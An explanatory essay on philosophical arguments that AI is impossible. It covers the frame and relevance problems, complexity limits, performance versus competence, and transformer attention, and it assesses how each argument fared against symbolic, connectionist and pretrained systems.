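# General arguments that AI is impossible, and how they fared as its methods changed

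## What is a general impossibility argument about AI, and what would count as surviving?

A general impossibility argument about artificial intelligence is an argument that no computing system, whatever its design, can do a certain thing. Since the 1960s, philosophers and scientists have made such arguments about, for example, judging what matters to a task, inferring the best explanation of some evidence, and meaning anything by a word. Since then, AI has moved from hand-written programs to networks that learn from examples, and then to very large networks trained on much of the written record. We can therefore check the arguments against machines that their proponents never had in mind.

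Impossibility arguments differ in how many kinds of program they cover. An n-gram model is a simple language program that guesses the next word from a fixed number of words before it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that no such model can add two arbitrary integers, because if the numbers are long enough, some of the digits will be too far back for the model to use. This result is sound, but it covers only one kind of program, and the limit can be avoided by using another kind. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches the general intelligence of human beings, is mathematically impossible for any program, which would rule out that remedy.

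They argue that no program can reproduce human intelligence, because computers execute algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and mathematics can model a complex system such as a human organism in its surroundings only partially and approximately. Their statistical argument is that a learning program minimises its error on a sample, and low error on the sample implies low error later only if later cases come from the same distribution. They argue that human affairs are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one history need not match the average over all possible histories. Suppose, for example, that a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05). But a single player who keeps going loses about 5% a round in the long run, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949.

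Landgrebe and Smith are right that this is a gamble, but a system can succeed without a guarantee of success, as people do in the same shifting world. Their argument also needs the premise that intelligent behaviour requires the entire system to function. They support this by noting that even partial dysfunction, as in psychiatric illness or intoxication, does damage. That is good evidence that a brain needs its parts, but poor evidence that a different machine needs the same ones.

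Many writers start from a narrow claim and infer a general one. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a classification of objections to machine consciousness, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) describe how someone observes that current algorithms lack something and infers that every digital approach will lack it too. They call this a pessimistic induction and class it among the objections that make machine consciousness improbable without showing it to be impossible. They also note that the same observation could instead suggest what to build next.

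### Three kinds of AI

Symbolic AI, also called classical AI, stores sentence-like structures of symbols together with explicit rules for handling them. Samuels (2018), in *Classical Computational Models*, explains that the rules are formal, meaning that they operate on the shapes of the symbols, much as long division operates on numerals. In a production system, a common design, each step of computation finds an if–then rule whose condition matches the contents of working memory and carries out its action. An example of such a rule is "if the knight is on square 8, move it to square 1". People write in most of what the system knows, so learning plays a small part. Doug Lenat's CYC took this furthest, aiming to codify the millions of items that make up common sense. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of the approach, held that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient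 means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Rutgers University's *Lecture 2 Quotes*). The word "necessary" makes this itself an impossibility claim about every machine that does not manipulate symbols.

A connectionist system stores what it learns as numbers. It is a network of simple units, and each connection between two units has a positive or negative weight. In one step, a unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights start at random values and change during training. The usual procedure, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to read English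 text aloud without being given any pronunciation rules. Its output began as noise, became something like babbling, and ended as fairly good pronunciation, even of text outside its training set. The line between connectionist and symbolic AI is not perfectly sharp, because some researchers build hybrids and others regard networks as the hardware on which a symbolic processor runs.

Pretrained models use the same machinery at an enormous scale. The main kind is the language model, which gets its weights from two rounds of training, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. At each step, the model computes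 a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, using an attention mechanism that lets each token draw information from the others. The program picks a token, appends it and repeats. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude from the fact that pretraining rewarded next-token prediction that prediction is all the model does. The training objective explains how the model got its weights but doesn't describe the computation they now carry out.

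### Computable, tractable and worst case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) defines a problem as computable if a computing device can solve it in principle. Alan Turing described a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, and showed that extra memory or cleverer basic operations would not enlarge the set of functions it can compute. He then found functions outside that set, which no machine of any architecture can compute. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends the result to other questions about what programs do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that, on the usual assumption that a Turing machine can model any physically possible system, these limits also hold for brains, which is a problem for anyone trying to show that people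 can do what machines cannot.

Many computable problems are still impractical to solve. Computer scientists call a problem tractable, or feasible, if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. The class of these problems is called P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts finding whether two whole numbers share a factor with finding the factors of one whole number. Euclid's method for the first task takes at most about five steps per decimal digit. Trying every smaller number, one way to do the second, takes a number of steps proportional to the number itself, which roughly doubles with each added binary digit. For a number with sixty binary digits, this can take more steps than there have been seconds since the universe began.

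The class NP consists of problems whose proposed answers are easy to check, even if finding one is hard, as with a large jigsaw puzzle. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of a close algebraic relative, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-recognised warm-up for P ≠ NP. Calling a task intractable because it is NP-hard therefore still relies on a respectable but unproven assumption.

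Complexity theorists usually measure a method by its worst case, the input of size n that needs the most steps. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of places, is NP-hard. Yet the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports an exact solution for that many stops, with a proof that no shorter route exists. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example with Tetris, where the hardness proof depends on block sequences designed to be hard, which ordinary play need never produce. A worst-case result therefore supports an impossibility argument only if hard instances turn up in the task at hand. Average-case theorems would give better support, but they require assumptions about which cases are common, and little is known about that for everyday problems.

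### Guerzhoy's classification

Guerzhoy uses these notions to sort the arguments for scepticism about language models into five types. His standard is human-level language generation, which he admits is hard to define. One possible definition is language that even experts cannot tell from a person's in any setting.

| Type | Claim about human-level language | Systems covered, if the claim is true |
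|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can generate it | All computing systems |
| Intractable | A Turing machine could generate it, but only in an infeasible number of steps | All conventional computing systems |
| Unlearnable | A feasible program may exist, but language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Systems trained in this way |
| Not representable | Language models lack the capacity to encode it | One family of designs |
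| Category error | Generating it is not a computational process | All computing systems |

Guerzhoy places the physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem under uncomputability, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about relevance under intractability. He also separates the claim that a task *is* uncomputable or intractable, which needs a proof, from the claim that it *may be*, which is a conjecture. He reads Fodor as offering a conjecture.

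His most useful finding is that many arguments that sound stronger are really about learnability. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that human-level language requires a model of the world, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions. Neither argument shows that a network could not encode such a model or such reasoning. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes, so the remaining dispute is whether training would find the right weights. Landgrebe and Smith, who reject nearly everything else in the case for machine intelligence, also accept that representational capacity is not the bottleneck.

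This finding depends partly on Guerzhoy's method, since by default he reads any claim that language models lack a certain mechanism as a claim about learning, and he gives no tally. But any argument that is about learnability can be right about the systems of its day and no longer hold ten years later, without any mistake in its logic, because what a system can learn depends on the data, the training method and the scale, and all three have changed enormously.

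### Three targets

Sceptics have argued about three things, often in the same book: what machines can do, how the human mind works, and whether a machine's states have real meaning. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, makes much the same distinctions in a footnote. He writes that whether a machine processes information as people do is a separate question from whether it is "minded" in some deeper sense, and from the engineering goal of building it.

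One machine that does X refutes the claim that no machine can do X. At least one premise of the argument for that claim must then be false, but we can't tell which from the machine's success alone.

A machine's success is less direct evidence about the human mind, because the machine may do the same thing by other means. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1950s that the statistics of word sequences could not reveal grammatical structure. Language models trained on such sequences now choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and Millière and Buckner review a large body of experiments indicating that the models track sentence structure. This is strong evidence against the claim that syntax cannot be learned from data even in principle. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that children have innate grammatical constraints, since the models train on orders of magnitude more words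 than any child encounters. A machine's success does undercut any inference of the form "only a mind built like this could do X, so ours must be built like this".

Claims about meaning are even harder to test against a machine's behaviour. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, which Samuels recounts, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to give correct answers in Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He already assumes that the answers are correct, so better answers from real machines cannot count against him. To use a machine's behaviour as evidence against the argument, a critic first needs a theory that ties meaning to what the machine does or to where its words come from.

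### Performance and competence

A test score alone does not establish a system's capacity. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does, from competence, its underlying capacity. The distinction is Chomsky's, and Firestone illustrates it with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet stare longer at an object that floats without support. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt it to machines. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Each can occur without the other, as when a student passes a test by cheating or a competent student fails one because of anxiety. Some language models fail a problem when developers allow them only a little intermediate reasoning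 and solve it when allowed more, with no change to the weights.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AI models to a cheating student who has memorised the answers. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, which found that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. That is a fair reason to distrust high scores on the test. But the audit covered 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and it found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. To that extent, the benchmark understated what the model could do. Memorisation also can't explain the proof of VP ≠ VNP, since there was no earlier proof to memorise.

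Better evidence comes from new test items and from interventions inside a network that show which mechanism produces the answer. Millière and Rathkopf add that the mechanism need not resemble the human one. A general procedure for adding numbers would count as competence at addition, however strange it looked, but a giant table of memorised sums would not.

### Four verdicts

An argument survives a change in AI's methods only if it keeps both its premises and its conclusion. If someone predicts that no machine will do X and then, after a machine does X, says that X was never the point, they have made a new argument that needs its own assessment.

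An argument is *refuted* if a machine does what the argument ruled out, or if one of its essential premises turns out to be false. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and that neither could "any pure LM". Guerzhoy notes that GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, proved the prediction wrong.

An argument is *answered for its original target only* when the reply works for the systems or tasks its author had in view but leaves a wider or neighbouring claim open. Chomsky's case against statistical learning comes close to this, because its claim about children remains unanswered.

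A difficulty is *relocated* if a change in AI methods removes it in one form and it returns in another. The builders of CYC had to write common sense in by hand. Pretrained models learn a great deal of it from text, but it is unclear how reliably they apply it in situations unlike their training data.

An argument is *untouched* if nothing that machines have done bears on its premises, as with the Chinese Room. This doesn't show that the argument is good, because it may be untouched either because it is deep or because nobody has said what would count against it. One author's claims can also receive different verdicts. Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic failed, but correct arithmetic cannot settle their other claim, that training on the form of language alone cannot in principle lead to meaning.

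## What was the frame problem, and how did logic-based AI solve part of it?

The frame problem began as a nuisance in writing axioms. Some researchers in symbolic AI hoped to give a robot its knowledge as sentences of formal logic, so that it could plan by proving that a sequence of actions would reach a goal. In 1969 two of them, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, tried this with the example of making a telephone call. Schubert (1990) recounts in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* that they wrote plausible axioms for looking up a number and dialling it, but could not prove that the plan would work, because the axioms did not rule out the possibility that looking up the number would make the telephone disappear.

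The logical frame problem, as McCarthy (1987) described it in *The Frame Problem Today*, is how to give rules for what an action does without listing everything it leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes were looking for a solution and did not argue that none existed. Philosophers later also used the name for the relevance problem, which is how a system finds what bears on its task without examining everything it knows. They based general arguments that AI is impossible on this second problem.

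### Painting and moving

Murray Shanahan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, gives an example with only two actions. Each has an axiom for its effect:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Object A is red and in the house. A robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its new position follows from the axioms. A conclusion follows logically from axioms only if it is true in every case they allow, and these axioms allow a case in which moving A turns it green.

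The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged. For example, moving x does not change its colour, and painting x does not change its location. With these axioms, both conclusions follow, but a larger world needs a great many of them. M actions and N properties make M × N pairs, and nearly every pair needs a frame axiom because most actions leave most properties alone. With 100 actions and 500 properties, there are 50,000 pairs. If each property can be changed by five of the actions, 2,500 pairs are effects and 47,500 are non-effects. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the number of frame axioms at about 2 × M × N, since a property that is false before an action also has to stay false.

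Somebody has to think of all these axioms, and a program has to search through them. Many of them are also not true. Schubert points out that the person you want to call may leave the house while you are consulting the phone book. Moving an object can also change its colour, for instance if you move it into a pot of paint.

### A rule with endless exceptions

People seem to manage with a single rule, which is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot state it because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose a robot's premises imply that A is blue after the move, and someone then adds that the move ended in a pot of green paint. A person would withdraw the first conclusion, but in classical logic it still follows and now contradicts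 the new fact. The designer can avoid this only by writing every exception into the rule beforehand, and nobody can think of them all.

So researchers built non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, a rule can allow a conclusion if nothing else contradicts it. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) shows how one such rule replaces the whole list of frame axioms. If a property holds before an action, and it is consistent to assume that it still holds afterwards, the rule allows the conclusion that it does. Object A is therefore taken to stay blue when the robot moves it, unless a premise about the pot of paint is added. McCarthy's own method, circumscription, labels each change as an abnormality and accepts only what is true in every history that has no unnecessary abnormalities.

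### The Yale shooting problem

These logics looked right, but few people had checked what followed from them in a practical case. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried them on a problem that a child could solve. It concerns a gun and a man, whom later tellings name Fred, and it has four axioms:

1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
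3. Shooting Fred with a loaded gun leaves him dead, and is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
4. A property that holds before an action also holds after it, unless the action is abnormal with respect to that property.

Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots. Nothing in the axioms makes waiting abnormal, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die. But two histories fit the axioms equally well.

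| | Intended history | Unwanted history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one abnormality | Shooting ends Fred's life | Waiting unloads the gun |

The intended history comes from reasoning forward in time, assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens. Loading does not kill Fred and waiting does not unload the gun, so by axiom 3 the shot must be abnormal. The unwanted history comes from reasoning backward from the end, assuming first that the shot is not abnormal and Fred survives it. By axiom 3, the gun cannot have been loaded at the time of the shot. But it was loaded before the wait, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded.

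Every history has at least one abnormality. These two have exactly one each, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so circumscription gives no reason to prefer the first. It permits only the conclusions that are true in both, so it establishes that Fred is alive until the shot but not whether he is alive afterwards.

Hanks and McDermott got the same result in Reiter's default logic and in a third logic, McDermott's own. Changing the notation for time made no difference. They concluded that the three logics were inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning. This impossibility result was sound, but like the result that an n-gram model cannot add arbitrary integers, it did not rule out other systems.

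Researchers quickly proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham suggested preferring the histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which rules out the one where the gun unloads itself. Hanks and McDermott agreed that this gave the right answer for the gun, but noted that it might not if several years passed between the loading and the shot. Their deeper objection concerned the original hope that one simple addition to logic would yield sensible defaults in any subject. If researchers first had to work out which history they wanted and then find a formula to select it, the circumscription axioms were "hopefully harmless decorations" and the preference was the real theory.

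### Listing what can change a colour

Another solution, which Andrew Haas proposed in 1987 and Schubert developed, needed no new logic. For each property, the designer lists the actions that could change it. In Schubert's example world, an object changes colour only if someone paints or dyes it. Moving object A does neither, so it follows by ordinary deduction that A is still blue in the garden.

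Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, gave this idea its best-known form, which he called in his subtitle "a simple solution (sometimes)". Write s for a situation and do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in s. As Brachman and Levesque set it out, each property F gets one successor-state axiom:

F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

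Here P stands for all the conditions under which a makes F true, and N for all the conditions under which a makes F false. In words, x has the property after the action if and only if the action gave x the property, or x had it already and the action did not take it away. For colour, if painting is the only action that matters, the axiom becomes:

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ≡ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = Paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c))

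After Paint(A, Blue), object A is blue, because the first half of the right-hand side is true. It is no longer red, because the action painted it a different colour. The original effect axiom did not settle whether A was still red. After Move(A, Garden), the first half is false, since moving is not painting. But A was blue beforehand and the action did not paint it another colour, so the second half is true and A is still blue. The proof also needs axioms stating that actions with different names are different actions, which Schubert covers with two general schemas.

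In the world of 100 actions and 500 properties, this takes 500 successor-state axioms, plus 100 axioms for the conditions under which each action is possible. These 600 axioms replace more than 47,500. The successor-state axioms are only a little longer, since the length of each is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its property. All 500 together mention about 2,500 effects, which the designer had to describe anyway.

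This approach also solves the Yale shooting problem. The axiom for the gun lists every action that can unload it. Waiting is not on the list, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills Fred.

These axioms are monotonic, so adding another cannot remove a conclusion. If the designer later thinks of the pot of paint, they have to rewrite the axiom for colour. The method therefore depends on the completeness assumption that the lists include everything that can change each property. Brachman and Levesque add that each property must depend on relatively few actions, and each action must have a definite outcome. Their basic version excludes simultaneous actions, continuous change and events outside the named actions.

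Within those limits, explicit lists can be safer than a default. Schubert describes a robot that drops an object without knowing whether it is fragile. Under his axioms, an object breaks only if the robot drops it, and a fragile object breaks when dropped. Neither "it broke" nor "it did not break" follows, which is correct. A robot using a method that minimises change would conclude that the object did not break, and hence that it was not fragile.

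### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Successor-state axioms reduce the number of axioms to write, but not necessarily the amount of computation. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which these axioms solve, from an inferential one. To work out the full state of the world after one move, a program may still have to apply the axiom for each of the 500 properties, including those the move did not change.

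Working programs had long used a cruder method to avoid this problem. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, kept a database of facts about the current situation. Each action came with a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add, and the program left the rest unchanged. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. The computation needed for each update depends on how many facts change, regardless of how many the robot knows.

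Its weakness is that the lists have to be right. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It deletes from its database the fact that the cup is in the cupboard and adds the fact that the cup is in its hand. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the database still has it in the cupboard. The designer could add spoons to the list for this action, but would also have to add teabags and anything else that fits in a cup.

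Schubert's axioms handle a similar case by inference. His robot picks up a box containing a cup and walks to another place. One axiom gives an object the same location as whatever carries it, and others determine what counts as carrying. The axioms imply that the cup has moved, the box is still blue, and the doormat is where it was. If a video camera was also at the starting point and the robot does not know whether the camera is attached to it, the axioms do not determine where the camera is now.

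Schubert also found a way to keep most of the speed of STRIPS. A program can safely leave facts alone if it first uses the lists of possible causes to flag any fact that the action might have changed. If a robot goes up to one of two adjacent windows, a program that skipped this step would still list the robot as not next to the second window, which may now be false. Schubert's program would mark that entry as questionable.

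### What the solution left to the designer

Shanahan, who cites his own work among the solutions, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the logical frame problem was "more-or-less solved" by the late 1990s. Gryz quotes a less favourable verdict from Leora Morgenstern, who wrote in 1996 that the solutions "have all failed in at least one respect". The two judgements are closer than they sound, because a full solution has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, and a method can fail on one of these and still work well on problems that don't involve it. Shanahan claims that the available methods are adequate for logic-based AI research, and they are clearly adequate for the examples of the painted object and the loaded gun.

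The logical frame problem was answered only for its original target. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, distinguish the designer's problem of finding a good set of rules and representations from the system's own problem of revising its beliefs correctly and efficiently as it acts. McCarthy and Hayes had posed the designer's problem, and Reiter solved it for a designer who has already decided which properties and actions the world contains and who knows which actions affect which properties.

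Jerry Fodor invented a property in 1987 to show how much depends on that decision. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is running, so when he turns it on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. It is then no longer obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged, which was the observation that justified the law of inertia.

One successor-state axiom is enough to handle fridgeons. Under it, a particle is a fridgeon after an action if the action switched the fridge on, or if the particle was already a fridgeon and the action did not switch the fridge off. Fodor's point is about which properties to count. If a designer tied every property in the robot's vocabulary to every appliance in the house in this way, nearly every action would appear in nearly every axiom, and the reduction from 47,500 axioms to 600 would bring very little benefit. No sensible designer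 would do that, but the principle that makes it wrong is hard to state. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, quote Fodor's description of the task, which is to formalise the distinction between "kooky facts" and "computationally relevant ones".

Nelson Goodman had raised the same kind of puzzle about induction in the 1950s. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue on that date. Predicting the future from the past works only if we choose the right properties, and the same is true of assuming that things will stay as they are.

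Schubert acknowledged this in a footnote, writing that it would be nice to have a proof that each action changes only a few properties if the terms are chosen well, and even better to have a procedure by which an agent could converge on those terms by interacting with the world. He thought that Fodor was demanding all this and more, and that most AI researchers took a more practical view. In practice, people chose the terms, so a robot that reasoned with Reiter's axioms never had to consider whether to keep track of fridgeons.

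## Do neural networks and language models still face the problem of relevance?

A robot working alone in an ordinary kitchen would have to decide quickly what to keep track of. This is the relevance problem. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduces it with a story about three robots.

Each robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb are on the same wagon. R1 pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes with it. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon but had not worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb too. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before acting. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their next robot, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant, but the bomb explodes while it sits outside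 the room adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

R2D1 fails because it has to consider each implication before it can ignore it, even if all its labels are correct. People somehow avoid this. When Dennett makes himself a midnight snack, he knows that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, but he doesn't think about it. His knowledge still guides him, since he would change his plan if someone told him that the turkey was poisoned. Dennett had no solution to offer, and he thought that everyone who wants to explain thinking as a physical process faces the problem, not just AI researchers.

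### The regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the difficulty to argue against symbolic AI. Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, had proposed giving programs "frames", descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts that normally matter there. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls objecting that the program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party, and that it needs another frame to pick out the features that identify one.

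Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes an earlier version of the argument, about a picture. To pick out two dots as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must separate shape and hair from shadows and highlights, and these features are relevant only in some broader context, such as a domestic scene. It then has to recognise the domestic scene. The argument has four steps:

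1. Which facts are relevant depends on the context.
2. A program can recognise the context only from features it has already selected as relevant.
3. It selects features by applying explicit rules to stored symbols, and which rule applies depends on the context.
4. So every selection requires an earlier one, without end.

Step 3 describes only symbolic AI. Murray Shanahan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise confines the thought experiment to robots that store sentence-like descriptions of the world. Wheeler traces the regress to the symbols. A symbol for a patch of light is the same in a kitchen and in a thunderstorm, so something else has to give it its significance. If that is another symbol, something else has to give that symbol its significance too.

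Defenders of symbolic AI replied that people also search only part of what they know, and make mistakes. Wheeler answers that a shortcut will often discard the wrong things unless it takes relevance into account, and if it does, it already has the ability we are trying to explain. The main obstacle is working out what to look for, rather than the amount of stored knowledge. Shanahan points out that a search engine, once given the words "banana" and "mandolin", can find every page that mentions both, among billions, in a fraction of a second.

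Dreyfus also had a broader worry, that no list drawn up in advance would cover every fact that might turn out to be relevant. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and an experienced bettor who learns of this will see that it matters.

### Robots that consult the world

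Dreyfus took his alternative from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people normally perceive things as already meaningful. For example, a teacher in a stuffy classroom opens a window and pays no attention to the chalk dust in the corners. On this view, experience has changed how the room looks to the teacher, so the teacher doesn't have to select a rule.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal description of their surroundings that could go out of date. Dreyfus thought this was an important advance, but objected that the robots responded only to a few fixed features. They avoided the problem of relevance because Brooks had put them in a world where the same features were always relevant.

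Wheeler is more hopeful about such machines. His favourite example is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket looking for a mate. Two nerve cells connect the cricket's ears to her movements, and they respond only to the rhythm of the male's song. Other sounds do not steer her, so she does not have to classify sounds and decide which matter. Wheeler takes this as a model of how to act appropriately *within* a context. Moving *between* an indefinite number of contexts is a different problem, for which he looks to systems where a great many parts continuously alter one another's effects.

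Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of smell in rabbits, in which learning one new odour shifts the brain's response to all the others. But he doubted that engineers could build on it. He argued that for things to matter to a machine as they matter to us, its program would have to include a detailed model of a human body, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background, and he thought there was no chance of this.

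The cricket shows that a system can respond to what is relevant without rules about relevance, but not that it needs a body to do so. To show that, Dreyfus would have had to rule out every other source of sensitivity to context, including learning from text.

### What connectionists promised

A connectionist network has no stored sentences to search and no explicit rules to choose between, so step 3 of the regress does not describe it. By the 1990s some people claimed that networks could handle the frame problem easily.

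Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, disagreed. They granted that distributed representations, in which many units together encode each item, looked promising, but doubted that these could encode and process large amounts of information with a complex structure. Suppose a spoon is in a cup and the cup is in a box. A network that registers only "spoon", "cup" and "box" can't work out what moves when someone lifts the cup, because it has lost the information about which contains which. Small networks could handle such relations in small, hand-made domains, but Haselager and Van Rappard questioned whether they would scale up to realistic ones. They concluded that the frame problem was as serious for connectionism as for symbolic AI.

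Ten years earlier, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had raised a different doubt. A useful network must generalise from its training examples to new inputs of the same type, but they asked what counts as the same type. If the designer chooses an architecture that allows only sensible generalisations, they argued, the network displays the designer's intelligence about one context and will lack the common sense to adapt to others. They suggested that a network might need a humanlike body and desires to generalise as we do.

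The doubt about scale, reasonable in 1998, has not held up. Pretrained models store an enormous amount of structured knowledge in distributed form, and can usually predict what happens to a spoon when someone lifts the cup it is in. Where a network's good generalisations come from is still an open question, discussed below as it applies to text.

### How attention weighs an input

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Its central operation is attention. Suppose a model has to continue this text: "The cup was in the cupboard. Ann carried the blue cup to the garden. The cup is now in the". The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and updates the list for the final "the" as follows:

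1. It multiplies each token's list by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter lists called the token's query, key and value. Roughly, the query encodes what a position needs, the key what a token can be matched on, and the value what it passes on.
2. It compares the query of the final "the" with the key of every token so far, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. This gives each token a score.
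3. It divides each score by the square root of the length of the key, which keeps the scores from growing too large.
4. It applies the softmax function, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The results are positive weights that add up to 1.
5. It multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to update the list for the final "the".

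The following made-up example uses only three of the earlier tokens. The query is (2, 2, 0, 0), so the square root in step 3 is 2.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garden | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.84 | (1, 0) |
| cupboard | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 | (0, 1) |
| blue | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |

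The weighted sum is (0.84, 0.11), so the last position now carries mostly information about the garden, and the model can make "garden" the most likely next word. Training adjusted the matrices to improve the predictions, without anyone writing a rule that a cup's latest location matters more than its earlier one. In this sense, attention is a learned measure of how much each part of the text matters at this point.

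A large model runs many such operations in parallel in each of dozens of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. By the later layers, the key for "garden" can reflect the fact that Ann took the cup there. In a network that applies attention to pictures, slight evidence for eyes can strengthen the evidence for a face, which can then strengthen the evidence for eyes. The design avoids Dreyfus's regress because neither the eyes nor the face has to be identified first, and the process stops after a fixed number of layers. This somewhat resembles the mutual influence between parts that Wheeler hoped for, although in most language models tokens draw only on earlier tokens.

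To find the relevant tokens, however, standard attention scores every token in the input against every earlier one. Each attention operation in each layer computes about 500,000 scores for an input of 1,000 tokens, and about 500 billion for a million tokens. Because the number of scores grows with the square of the input's length, complexity theorists would call the task tractable, and modern chips compute many scores at once. Like R2D1, which ran out of time because it ignored things one by one, a transformer considers everything in front of it, but it uses very little computation on each item.

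A drawback of the softmax function is that no weight is ever exactly zero. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 3 after the division and all the others have 0. The relevant token gets 17% of the weight among 100 others, but only 0.2% among 10,000. Training can compensate by widening the gap between the scores. A gap of about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, would give the relevant token half the weight among 10,000 others.

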